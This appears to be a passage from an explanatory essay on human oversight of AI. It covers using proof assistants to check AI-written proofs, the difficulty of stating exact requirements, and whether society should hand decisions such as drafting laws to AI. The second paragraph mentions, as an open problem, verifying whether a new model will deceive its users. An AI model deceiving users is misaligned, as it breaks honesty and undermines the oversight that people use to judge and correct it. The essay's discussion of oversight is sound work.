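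A third reply is that checking work can be much easier than doing it. Finding the two prime numbers that multiply to give a very large number is hard, but multiplying them to check the answer is easy. Mathematicians can similarly check proofs with programs called proof assistants. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* says its writer would never trust a language model's proof that she could not verify, but notes that a proof assistant can check whether an argument really proves its claim, without using AI. People then need to trust only the checking program, not the system that wrote the proof.

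Formal proof is therefore the best available answer to the problem of using AI to check AI, wherever people can state exactly what they want to prove. They can do this in mathematics, for many properties of computer chips and for some software. Stating the right requirement still takes skill. If engineers ask only that a program's output always be in alphabetical order, a program that always returns an empty list meets the requirement. For many of the most important questions, such as whether a new model will deceive its users, nobody has an exact statement to prove. A correct proof can also leave people with no idea why the result is true, which was the medallists' complaint.

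### Should people hand decisions to AI?

None of these replies makes it easier for a society organized around AI to stop using it. How hard it is to stop depends on which decisions people hand over. Letting AI complete a task, such as driving a car, is different from letting it govern a society.

A passenger in a driverless car cannot take over in the half-second before a crash, and may be safer not trying. But voters can still decide where such cars may go, who pays when they cause an accident, and whether to allow them at all. There is also a strong case for letting AI make the decisions it makes better than people do. A patient who refuses a more accurate AI diagnosis to keep a doctor in practice runs a higher risk of being misdiagnosed.

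Kaczynski's argument is about the combined effect of handing over many tasks. A government that let AI draft its laws, assess tax returns and decide which crimes the police should investigate would have handed over much of the work of governing without ever voting to do so. People need to be able to judge the results, change the instructions and take the work back. In its published constitution for its models, Anthropic aims for them not to undermine human oversight. Even if the models met that aim, people would still need enough knowledge to notice a mistake and enough independence from the system to act on it.
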